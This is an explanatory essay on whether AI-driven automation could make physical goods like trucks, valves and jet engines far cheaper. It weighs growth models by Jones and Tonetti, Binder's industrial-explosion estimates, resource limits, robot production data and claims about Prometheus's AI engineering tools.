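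In the same accounts, owners of capital received 52% of the value that the American motor industry added to its purchased materials and parts in 2017. If that split applied roughly to the 44% of the truck's cost that comes from transformation, free labour at the carmaker would save about 21% of the total, and the truck would cost about $31,600. The rest of the 44% would still go to the owners of machines and buildings. This overstates the cost of the machines, since the capital share also includes profit, but it shows how little free labour at a single stage of production would save if machines stayed at their present price.

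Productivity in the motor industry grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017. At that rate, the labour and machine time needed to make a truck would take more than two centuries to fall by a factor of forty. In the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year, the same fall would take 29 years. A forecast for physical goods therefore depends largely on whether AI can make productivity in the rest of industry grow as fast as it did in computers.

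### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulated both possibilities. In their simulations, part of each year's output funds research that improves machines. The machines then take over more tasks, including research, so automation speeds up further automation. Weak links slow this loop as long as people have to do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti assumed, by judgement, that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year.

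One simulation assumes the historical pattern of private business continues. In the March version, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones's slides from May give slightly higher figures of 2.6% and 15%. The paths look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

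The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. The May slides show growth passing 7% by 2030 and reaching 13% in 2040, compared with 9.6% in the March version. In that version, income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks remained for people.

Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves something out. It includes tasks, workers, ideas and capital, but no land, ore or limit on energy. Capital can grow without end because some output can always be invested in more of it. The simulations are evidence that human labour can slow growth for a long time, but they can't show that materials set a minimum cost, because the model includes no materials that can run out.

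### How soon the last tasks are automated

Critics of the model mostly accept its logic but dispute its timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier version, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. He notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. For example, if welding were the last expensive step in making a truck, every carmaker would work on cheaper welding.

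This incentive doesn't guarantee success. Builders have long had good reason to use less labour, yet Potter finds that construction productivity often fails to improve. Coey's argument would be more convincing with evidence that research aimed at a bottleneck usually removes it within a decade or two.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing tasks, alongside ordinary labour and capital. Companies could add more of them by investing in AI, so the slow growth of the human workforce would hold back output less. The model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough, so digital workers would mainly change when that happens. Coey's further point is harder to answer. He argues that data from the past 40 years may be a poor guide to the AI of the past few. The parameters that govern research might themselves change if AI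 helps scientists choose better experiments. Coey has not built a model with these features, and he quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a similar model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects at least 30% growth by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), he attributes almost all of this gap to the date when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030. He reads Jones's slower assumptions as implying the 2040s or later. He thinks Jones's model would roughly match his forecast if it used a date around 2030.

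McCluskey's evidence is stronger for mental work than for manual work. He relies mainly on the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer and on other tests of cognitive skill, and argues that the same trend will extend to physical tasks. He also cites research on robot dexterity, and considers the remaining problems fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which was still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military research agency, ran its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But cars had to cope with rare and dangerous situations on public roads, while a factory robot can work behind a fence in a space engineers designed for it. McCluskey's date may therefore be more realistic for making trucks than for repairing old houses.

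McCluskey adds that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model because output grows with the number of machines once machines do every task, but it would not be true if something else were scarce. McCluskey expects growth after 2030 to run into limits more like energy, and how much those limits hold back output would again depend on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

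Jones accepts that full automation would change the outcome. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". His May slides conclude that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" Jones and his critics therefore disagree much more about when robots will take over the last human tasks than about what would follow.

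Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's article and writes Conversable Economist, notes that AI "is not going to create more land or natural resources", a limit that would remain even with complete automation. Suppose that 5% of the price of a $40,000 truck ultimately goes to the owners of scarce resources such as ore deposits and land, and that everything else becomes free. Under the cost formula, the truck would cost $2,000 with a fixed recipe, or about $550 with an elasticity of 0.3, because its makers would use less of the scarce resources. These figures hold only if the resources keep their present price, and a world buying many more trucks would probably push that price up.

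## The case that automation lowers the cost of materials and machines too

People who hold the third view argue that most of what a carmaker spends on steel pays for the crews and furnaces at the steelworks and for the miners, drills and trains that supply the ore. They think only a small part goes to the owner of the ore in the ground. If AI and robots did the work at each of these stages, the $22,000 of inputs in a $40,000 truck would get cheaper along with the assembly. Potter's ratios would still limit what one factory can save, but they would no longer limit the price of the truck.

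### From ore to finished product

Suppose a mine spends $0.50 on labour to dig the ore for one unit of a product. It also pays $0.05 in resource rent, the payment to the owner of a scarce natural resource beyond the cost of extracting it. A factory then spends another $0.50 on labour to turn the ore into the product. Machines might replace the workers at no cost, or for $0.05 at each stage.

| Who does the work | Mine | Resource rent | Factory | Total cost |
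|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at both stages | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $1.05 |
| Free machines in the factory only | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0 | $0.55 |
| Free machines at both stages | $0 | $0.05 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Machines costing $0.05 at each stage | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.15 |

When people do all the work, the product has an output-to-input cost ratio of about 1.9, close to that of the BMW parts. By Potter's formula, the largest possible saving is 48%, which is what free machines in the factory would save. If the machines in the mine were free too, the saving would be 95%. If the machines in both places cost a tenth as much as the workers, it would be 86%. A low ratio in the final factory is therefore poor evidence of how far the cost could fall if the whole supply chain were automated.

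A truck has thousands of parts, but we can break down its price in the same way. If we trace every purchase back far enough, only wages, charges for machines and buildings, rents and taxes are left. Automation replaces wages with machine charges, so how cheap a truck can get depends mostly on those charges and on rents.

Automation can raise or lower rents. Ore sells for what it costs to produce at the worst mine in use, and the owner of a better mine keeps the difference as rent. In the example, if the worst mine spends $0.55 on labour, the owner of the $0.50 mine keeps $0.05. Machines that did the work for a tenth of the cost would reduce the two mines' costs to $0.055 and $0.05, and the rent to half a cent. But a cheap product would also sell in much larger numbers, which would bring worse mines into use. If the worst of them needed $0.20 of machine work per unit, ore would sell for $0.20,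 the better mine's rent would rise to $0.15, and the product would cost $0.25. Some resources, such as land in the middle of a city, have no worse source to bring into use. If the rent on such a resource reached $0.95, the product would cost $1.05 again, even though machines still cost only $0.05 at each stage.

The machine charge depends on what investors could earn elsewhere. Suppose each stage needs machines worth $0.25 for every unit it makes in a year, and a tenth of their value wears out annually. If the owners require a 10% return, the yearly charge is 20% of $0.25, or $0.05 per stage. If they require 80%, the charge rises to $0.225 per stage, and the product costs $0.50 instead of $0.15. Machines that could copy themselves in under a year would offer a return of about 80%.

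### How fast machines could make more machines

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast that copying could happen. Binder is a physicist by training and works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He starts with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the machines and buildings each industry uses and how quickly they wear out. He then assumes that AI and robots can do every job, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

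In 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann described the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all of its output back into production. With a single industry, this von Neumann growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

where *a* is the share of output that production uses up as inputs, *b* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. An industry that uses up half its output, needs $0.75 of capital per dollar of output and loses 7% of that capital a year could grow at a rate of about 0.60 a year. Growth compounds continuously here, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or a little under 14 months.

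Real industries need one another's products, so Binder replaces the three numbers with three tables, *A*, *B* and *D*. If *x* lists the output of every industry, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Each industry must produce enough to supply the inputs that all industries use up (*Ax*), replace worn-out capital (*Dx*) and add the new capital that growth requires (*gBx*). Only one growth rate lets all industries keep growing together, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain.

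With free labour and 2017 working hours, Binder calculates that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. Once he includes the cost of robots and computing, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

Binder assumes that a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000 at the volumes of the car industry and that the robot works around the clock. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoids have mostly cost far more than this, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. For the robots' computing, Binder uses a 2020 estimate that a million billion calculations per second could match a human brain. By that estimate, one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could supply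 the computing for about 130 workers. The plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so he also tries costs ten times as high for both robots and computing. With plants running around the clock, this lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The effect is modest because robots and data centres are a small part of what the economy has to build.

The next table converts his results into doubling times. Each row adds a cost to the one above it.

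| Doubling time in years | 2017 working hours | Staffed around the clock | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing at the assumed cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Waiting for equipment and buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The doubling time of "about a year" therefore assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. People would presumably want to consume some of it, so the last row uses a standard economic model of how much they would save. The result isn't peculiar to the United States. A coarser version of the calculation gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years with free labour across 16 rich countries, after leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are unreliable.

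Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that even these figures are conservative, because factories in 2017 used methods designed around people and their wages. When he let the methods change, his central estimate fell to between four and eight months. Part of the drop came from returning to the methods of 1947, when industry used more workers and fewer machines for each unit of output. An economy with cheap robots could copy that industry faster than a modern one. This result is much less certain, because he had to compare goods that have changed a great deal over seventy years.

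### Ore, oil and building time

Rapid growth would force miners into poorer deposits, and the cost of the equipment they need rises roughly in proportion to the amount of rock they have to process. Among the common metals, copper has the worst problem. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the poorest ore in use would fall to 0.25% copper in an economy five times as large, doubling the equipment needed per tonne of copper, and to 0.15% in an economy ten times as large, multiplying the equipment needed by 3.3. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

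Before that point, manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Iron, which matters far more for machines and buildings, hardly gets scarcer: its multiplier is only 1.4 in an economy ten times as large. Binder finds that realistic depletion of metals would lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02.

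That is more reassuring about growth than about prices. Mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs can rise severalfold with little effect on total output, even as products that rely on one scarce metal become much more expensive. For example, some equipment for making hydrogen needs iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of it a year. The owner of a deposit of such a metal could collect a large rent even if the rest of the economy were growing very fast.

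Oil is the exception among bulk resources because it could run short. People have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's machines and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that increasing them fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. Coal would last much longer but would do enormous damage to the climate. He therefore considers an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With costs projected for 2030 and plants staffed around the clock, that economy doubles in 1.4 years on nuclear power or 1.5 years on solar power with batteries, compared with 0.9 years for one on fossil fuels. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, too little to last the night, and leaves out new transmission lines, so the doubling time is probably longer than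 1.5 years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* is more sceptical, arguing that the kinds of resources now in use could not support thirty times today's GDP. Binder's own figures support this claim for oil but not for iron or aluminium, and the claim doesn't rule out substitutes. GDP could also grow thirtyfold without thirty times as much metal if people spent much of the extra income on services.

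Construction time slows growth because steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing. A year's wait costs little for an investor who could earn 5% elsewhere, but a lot in an economy that could have doubled in that time. With no wait, Binder's round-the-clock economy doubles in 0.9 years. If capital tied up in buildings has to wait two years before it produces anything, the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. Binder usually assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is possible, though most factories take one to two years. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders install the last materials just before the factory opens.

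### Why goods would get dearer first

Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes the wrong things. The United States produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that robot factories would need. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In that model, electricity generation, which takes a lot of capital to expand, doubles after about four years and again after another two.

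During those first years, he expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods "would rise, not fall." Idle factories would reopen because manufacturing would be more profitable, and more people might work in factories than before. He infers the price rise from how scarce machines would be, since his model tracks physical quantities and doesn't calculate prices. The inference is convincing because truck makers and robot makers both buy steel, motors and electronics, and nobody can double the supply of those in a month.

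The ore example shows roughly how large the effect could be. In von Neumann's model, the return on capital equals the growth rate the economy could reach by reinvesting everything, which is about 80% a year in Binder's round-the-clock case. At that return, the fully automated product costs $0.50. If bidding also doubled the price of the machines, the product would cost $0.95. A rise in the resource rent from $0.05 to $0.20 would then bring the cost to $1.10, more than when people do all the work.

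Goods would become really cheap some time after fast growth began, once new machines were no longer so scarce and their owners had to accept an ordinary return. Binder thinks that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled in four years, then in two, and then about once a year, it would pass ten times its present level in the eighth year after AI became able to do all the work. That roughly fits Binder's own guess of a decade or so.

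### From model to robot factory

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, divides the build-up into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories take over and copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, molecular machinery of the kind Drexler describes copies itself in days or weeks.

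Binder estimates about the same doubling time for the robot factories. The stage with human workers matters for prices because early shortages would be milder if AI could get much more out of today's workers and factories. A tenfold gain looks high, though. In Binder's figures, running every plant for every hour of the week only about doubles the output from the same machines, so the rest would have to come from new machines or much better methods.

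Epoch AI's bottom-up study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots are mostly for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, which do most of the useful work, takes about eight years to double.

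If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, their makers would first need factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. For comparison, during the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and government-funded synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

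Parts are the other constraint. Most of a robot's components are already made in enormous numbers, but each joint needs a precision gearbox called a reducer, which slows the motor's rotation and increases its force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A humanoid uses six, along with other types, so the entire supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

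In Binder's changeover, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. Much of the gap between his figures and Denain and Rivière's comes from what each study includes. Denain and Rivière set aside robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, so their figures are probably too low for a world in which AI can do any job. But Binder's input-output method has a weakness too. He builds his robot industry out of averages for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, so his model can expand "machinery" as a whole even if that doesn't include enough reducers, the gearboxes a robot needs to walk.

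### What could go wrong with the estimate

The model assumes that AI can do all human work, as Binder openly says. He describes slow-growth forecasts as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. He adds that this prediction "may be right", but that it is a claim about technology. Jones and his critics likewise disagreed mainly about timing. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. We can't use any of these models to predict whether such machines will be built.

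Binder argues that a few tasks that can't be automated would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if anybody can do the remaining task. If that task is maintaining chip-making equipment, a former truck driver can't simply take it over, and the wages of those who can would become part of the price of everything.

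Advanced chips might be such a bottleneck even with full automation. Data centres make up only half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which suggests chips wouldn't slow it much. Readers of the series objected that a chip factory takes years to build and depends on very specialised suppliers, so its small share of spending understates its importance. Binder replied that builders could make up for long waits by starting more factories, and that older kinds of chip are easier to produce in bulk, but admitted he had not looked into it in detail. An average over 398 industries is a poor way to find out, for the same reason it misses the reducers.

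Demand might also run out. No household will buy a car every other day, and people who had lost their jobs might not be able to afford one. Trammell and Korinek think wages could rise or fall in such an economy, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Binder argues that growth wouldn't depend on consumer demand, because companies and countries would keep reinvesting to compete with one another. Weak demand would be less of an obstacle to low prices than to growth. Machines would stand idle, their owners would accept lower returns, and prices would move towards short-run marginal cost. But new investment would stop, and the people who most needed cheap goods might have no income.

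The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood." That seems fair, because governments might refuse permission for the mines and power plants, or investors might not fund years of construction while the technology kept changing. Binder expects regulation to delay the build-up but not stop it, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. His tables contain no evidence for or against this political judgement.

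### Where factory robots stand in late 2026

Robots are still far from doing all physical work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

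This is useful factory work, and until recently it took either a person or a machine built for the purpose. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the test was a proof of concept and that the company did not disclose how many attempts it covered, how long they took or how fast the line ran. Whether the robot saves money depends on these details. If the 96% refers to single brackets, for example, a container of ten would be fully correct only about two-thirds of the time, and someone would have to fix the rest.

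Results for hands are weaker. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own figures for its previous model, released in July. A humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but screwed one in in only 36% and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described the robots as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. According to 凤凰网, the November model raised success rates by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline across more than 200 tasks and worked 20 to 30% faster. Even doubling the July model's success rate for screwing in a light bulb would raise it to only 72%.

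Binder doesn't think robots need humanlike hands. People have farmed and welded with artificial hands made of two rigid hooks, and a factory designed for machines could mount tools directly on robot arms. This is close to Drexler's argument for machines that each make one motion. It makes sense for new factories but is less helpful for repairing an old steelworks, which the whole-chain argument also requires.

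### What divides the three views

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that people can at least partly check before AI can do everything. One is engineering's share of a product's cost. Engineering may be most of the cost of a satellite or a batch of 100 brackets, so AI could make these far cheaper even if mines and steelworks didn't change. It is a much smaller share of the cost of a mass-produced truck, so getting the price down to $1,000 would also require cheaper materials and machines.

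Prices also depend on whether automated fabrication removes the need for large production runs. Drexler's single-purpose lines are extremely cheap per unit only when volume is high or design is nearly free. If one general-purpose machine could switch between making hinges and valves at close to mass-production cost, small markets could have cheap goods too. Otherwise, low prices will still depend on selling millions of the same thing.

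The second and third views disagree most about input costs. Mines, smelters and power plants have been automating for a long time. If automation lowers their prices, the minimum cost of making the truck also falls. If poorer ore, higher rents or the cost of capital absorb the savings, that minimum stays roughly at the level implied by Potter's ratios.

Finally, prices depend on how long new capacity takes to build. A plant built in six months can relieve a shortage before the next model year, but if construction takes five years, the plant's products could stay expensive through most of Binder's boom, even if the finished plant ran without workers.

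## How far AI has cut the cost of engineering

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos says AI can already finish overnight some engineering jobs that used to take a team most of a year. He and the physicist Vik Bajaj run Prometheus, a start-up that builds AI for engineers, and they spoke at a Semafor conference on 17 November 2026. 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI*, covered the talk for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. By that account, 10 to 20 engineers used to need six to nine months to design an analog chip (which handles continuous signals such as sound), a radio or a valve, and Prometheus's system now does it in 12 hours. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Such A Funny Idea*, gives the same 12 hours for analog chips and radios.

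The figure comes from the man selling the tool. As of November, Prometheus had not said when it would release a product, so engineers elsewhere can't yet check how good the 12-hour designs are.

### What Prometheus is building

In GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time*, Bezos calls Prometheus "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design (CAD), but adds that this is an oversimplification. CAD programs record the shape an engineer draws. Prometheus aims to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that would also propose the shape, predict how it behaves and work out how to make it. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reports that the company focuses on prototyping and other work before production, and does not make robots or automate factories.

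Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in its first round and $12 billion in its second, which it announced in June 2026. The rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion in November. 宇航猿 notes that the June figure included some earlier commitments, which may explain the gap. The company had about 150 employees in June and 250 by November.

Much of the money goes to computing and training data. Language models learned from text on the internet, but the internet has no complete collection of foundries' casting records. Bezos and Bajaj told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that they create most of their data themselves and that the rest includes test results from manufacturers they would not name. Prometheus generates much of its data by simulating physics, but a model trained on simulations also learns their mistakes. Correcting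 them takes measurements from real factories, which are hard to get. Bezos said in November that experienced workers in precision casting still look for cracks in X-ray images, add insulation to parts of the mould and try again. Many casting factories have no digital sensors.

The number of processes makes this harder. Bezos told CNBC (2026) that there are thousands of manufacturing processes, including hundreds of kinds of welding. An early Prometheus researcher, speaking anonymously, doubted that a single "general engineer" can exist.

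### The price of a design team

Designing a valve the old way took 60 engineer-months (10 people for six months) to 180 (20 people for nine), by Bezos's figures. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, including overheads such as office space and software, the design costs $1.2 million to $3.6 million. The design cost per valve depends on how many the firm sells.

| Units sold | Design cost per unit, 60 engineer-months | Design cost per unit, 180 engineer-months |
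|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| 100,000 | $12 | $36 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.20 | $3.60 |

The cost of engineering could be most of the price of a special valve for a rocket or a chemical plant, because a firm might sell only a few hundred of them. For a radio chip that goes into a million phones, it is about one to three dollars per chip.

The table shows the most a customer could save on design, because Prometheus has to charge for computing time and engineers have to check the result. If two engineers spent a month checking, that would add $40,000, or $400 per unit in a run of 100. Prometheus also has its own first-copy cost, the $14.5 billion that investors have put in. If customers saved $1.2 million to $3.6 million per design, they would need between about 4,000 and 12,000 such designs to save that much in total. The world's engineers could plausibly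 need that many, and each design after that would cost little more than the computing and the checking.

### Which steps have become faster

Design is only one part of engineering a product. Adam Grosser spent a year interviewing engineers, academics, company founders and executives about AI. His paper for the MIT Mobility Initiative, *The Intelligent Workflow* (2025), follows a product from first research to disposal. The table combines his account with examples from Prometheus and its competitors.

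| Step | What AI can do now | What still takes people or physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Draft targets from a short request and ask about unclear points | Deciding which goals matter most and which limits are firm |
| Concept | Propose and compare many layouts | Choosing one |
| Detailed design | Generate shapes that meet stated loads and limits | Catching limits that nobody wrote down |
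| Simulation | Predict how a shape behaves almost at once | Slower, more exact calculations for the finalists |
| Prototype | Narrow down which versions to build | Making the parts and putting them together |
| Test | Suggest tests and learn from the results | Running real hardware under heat, load and wear |
| Certification | Check a design against written rules and keep records | Producing evidence that a regulator accepts |
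| Production planning | Propose schedules and inspect parts by camera | Trial runs on the actual machines |

The first four steps happen on a computer, and AI has sped these up most. A Prometheus engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the company's system, in a single sentence, to design one. According to 宇航猿, the system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors on one shaft. It chose the last, which is what NASA built, and sized the blades for the thin Martian air. It also drew up requirements and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear.

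The system did a lot of work from one sentence, but it may have learned the answer during training, because NASA's helicopter is famous and engineers have written a great deal about it. A better test would be to have the system design a machine that nobody has designed yet, and then to fly that machine.

### How simulation got cheaper

Engineers have traditionally used a program called a solver to predict whether a valve will crack. The solver divides the valve into thousands or millions of small cells and uses partial differential equations to calculate how pressure, heat and stress pass from each cell to its neighbours. The result is usually accurate, but the calculation is slow, and setting it up can take days or weeks.

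A surrogate model skips most of this calculation. Developers run the solver on many example shapes and train a neural network to predict the results. The network can then estimate the stress in a new valve almost immediately, so an engineer can change a curve and see the effect without waiting. *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one common type, the neural operator, which is designed for this kind of equation. PhysicsX, a competitor of Prometheus, already sells tools that automate simulation, and the big engineering-software companies Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence have added AI to their products.

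A surrogate needs solver time before it can make any predictions. If the solver takes ten hours per shape and the network needs 1,000 solved examples, producing them takes 10,000 hours. That is worthwhile only if the engineers want to try more than about 1,000 shapes, which they often do because the same network can serve a whole family of valves. Engineers can also reduce the number of examples needed by building the physical equations into the training, so that the model is penalized for breaking them.

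AI surrogates' predictions are most reliable for shapes close to their training examples. Grosser rates their accuracy as "variable" and recommends them for early screening, with the slower solvers for final validation. Validation matters because even a fairly accurate surrogate can pass more bad designs than good ones. Suppose AI generates 1,000 valve designs, of which ten are good. If the surrogate passes all ten but also wrongly passes 5% of the 990 bad ones, or about 50, then about five out of six designs that pass are bad.

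Generating ten times as many candidate designs would result in ten times as many faulty ones passing the checks. Engineers therefore have more to check as designs get cheaper, unless the checks improve. Grosser calls this the "verification gap". A generated part can meet every limit the engineer specified and still fail because of one the engineer forgot, such as how many times it can flex before it cracks.

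### Building it and proving that it works

Bajaj told CNBC that teams usually spend years building prototypes to prove that a jet engine design works. AI can reduce the number of prototypes by ruling out bad designs earlier, and engineers can use simulation to find where a part is most likely to fail. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect a real component to a simulated machine so they can look for problems before the rest of the machine exists.

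Engineers still have to run physical tests, which can take a long time when they need to learn something like how a valve ages in salt water. They can speed up ageing by raising the temperature or the load, but they need some evidence from ordinary use to know whether the accelerated test is representative. Mistakes also do much more damage than they do in software. 宇航猿 writes that a chatbot's mistake might spoil some marketing copy, while an engineering model's mistake could burst a valve under pressure or ruin a whole batch of chips.

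Grosser goes further, writing that AI has "collapsed the need for physical validation" in the car industry, with simulation replacing crash tests, wind tunnels and clay models. He supports this with industry commentary about a trend towards fewer prototypes, which is a much weaker claim. A carmaker can rely quite heavily on simulation because it has crashed hundreds of similar cars and can check its simulations against the results, but a company with a new kind of aircraft has no such record.

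Certification adds a separate delay, because the engineers have to convince a regulator as well as themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration reviews aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices and drugs. Grosser expects regulators to ask for a repeatable process: a fixed version of the AI model, a record of the instructions and limits the engineers gave it, and a standard set of tests. A company that changes its model every month would have to keep the old version available for as long as anyone might need to reproduce the design.

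AI can prepare much of this paperwork, and Deutscher reports that some tools already check components against regulations. This could save engineers a lot of time, but it wouldn't shorten the tests.

### Designs that people have built and tested

One of the clearer cases is a battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes. General Motors needed one that would work in extreme cold. Aionics, a company that combines physical simulation with machine learning, searched for a suitable mixture instead of testing mixtures one by one. Grosser reports that the electrolyte worked fully at −90°C, compared with −20°C for the industry's previous best, and that finding, making and testing it took less than three months.

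A physical test confirmed this large improvement. But this is a favourable case for AI, because a chemist can mix a few millilitres of a new liquid in an afternoon, whereas a prototype engine takes months to build. A car battery also has to last for many years, which a three-month project can't test directly, and better performance in the cold isn't evidence that the battery got cheaper.

In the other case, Under Control Robotics took less than four months to go from a concept to a humanoid robot that could climb stairs and cross rough ground. The robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and keeps those that work. AI therefore replaced the engineers who would have written the walking program, a task that used to be one of the slowest parts of such a project. This doesn't show that AI designed the legs, and the motors and gearboxes cost the same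 however the robot learned to use them.

Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, is trying Prometheus's tools on two projects. Those trials should be more informative than the helicopter because rocket parts clearly pass or fail their tests. They will be most useful if Blue Origin publishes how many designs failed, how many engineers worked on them and how the cost compares with that of similar parts.

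### Ten years for a jet engine

Bezos told Axios that a customer who asks for the same jet engine with 10% more thrust might wait ten years, because the engine is so complex. Design time is a small part of the problem. More thrust usually means more heat, stress or airflow, so one change affects many parts, and the maker has to prove that they still work together.

Bezos spoke on CNBC of a thousand people working for ten years or more on a new generation of engine, and he and Bajaj agreed that this might fall to one year. Suppose the ten years consist of four for design and simulation, four for prototypes and tests, and two for certification and production planning. If AI made design and simulation ten times as fast, the project would still take 6.4 years. To finish in one year, the company would have to fit the other six years of work into about seven months. This split is only illustrative,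 but under any split, the steps that AI can't shorten must fit within the year.

Cutting the work from ten years to one would save billions of dollars in total, but only a small share of each engine's cost. At $20,000 a month each, a thousand people cost $240 million a year, or $2.4 billion over ten years. If the company's investors require a 10% annual return, that grows to about $4 billion by the time the engine goes on sale, or $400,000 per engine over 10,000 engines. The same team working for one year would cost about $25,000 per engine, including the return. For an engine that costs $10 million, the saving is a little under 4%.

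Bezos hopes for more than that. He told Hoffman that ten engineers might do in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years, a hundredfold reduction in labour. But even if engineers worked for free, our hypothetical engine would get only 4% cheaper. A faster cycle would help more by letting the maker improve the engine several times in a decade, so that it burned less fuel or used fewer parts.

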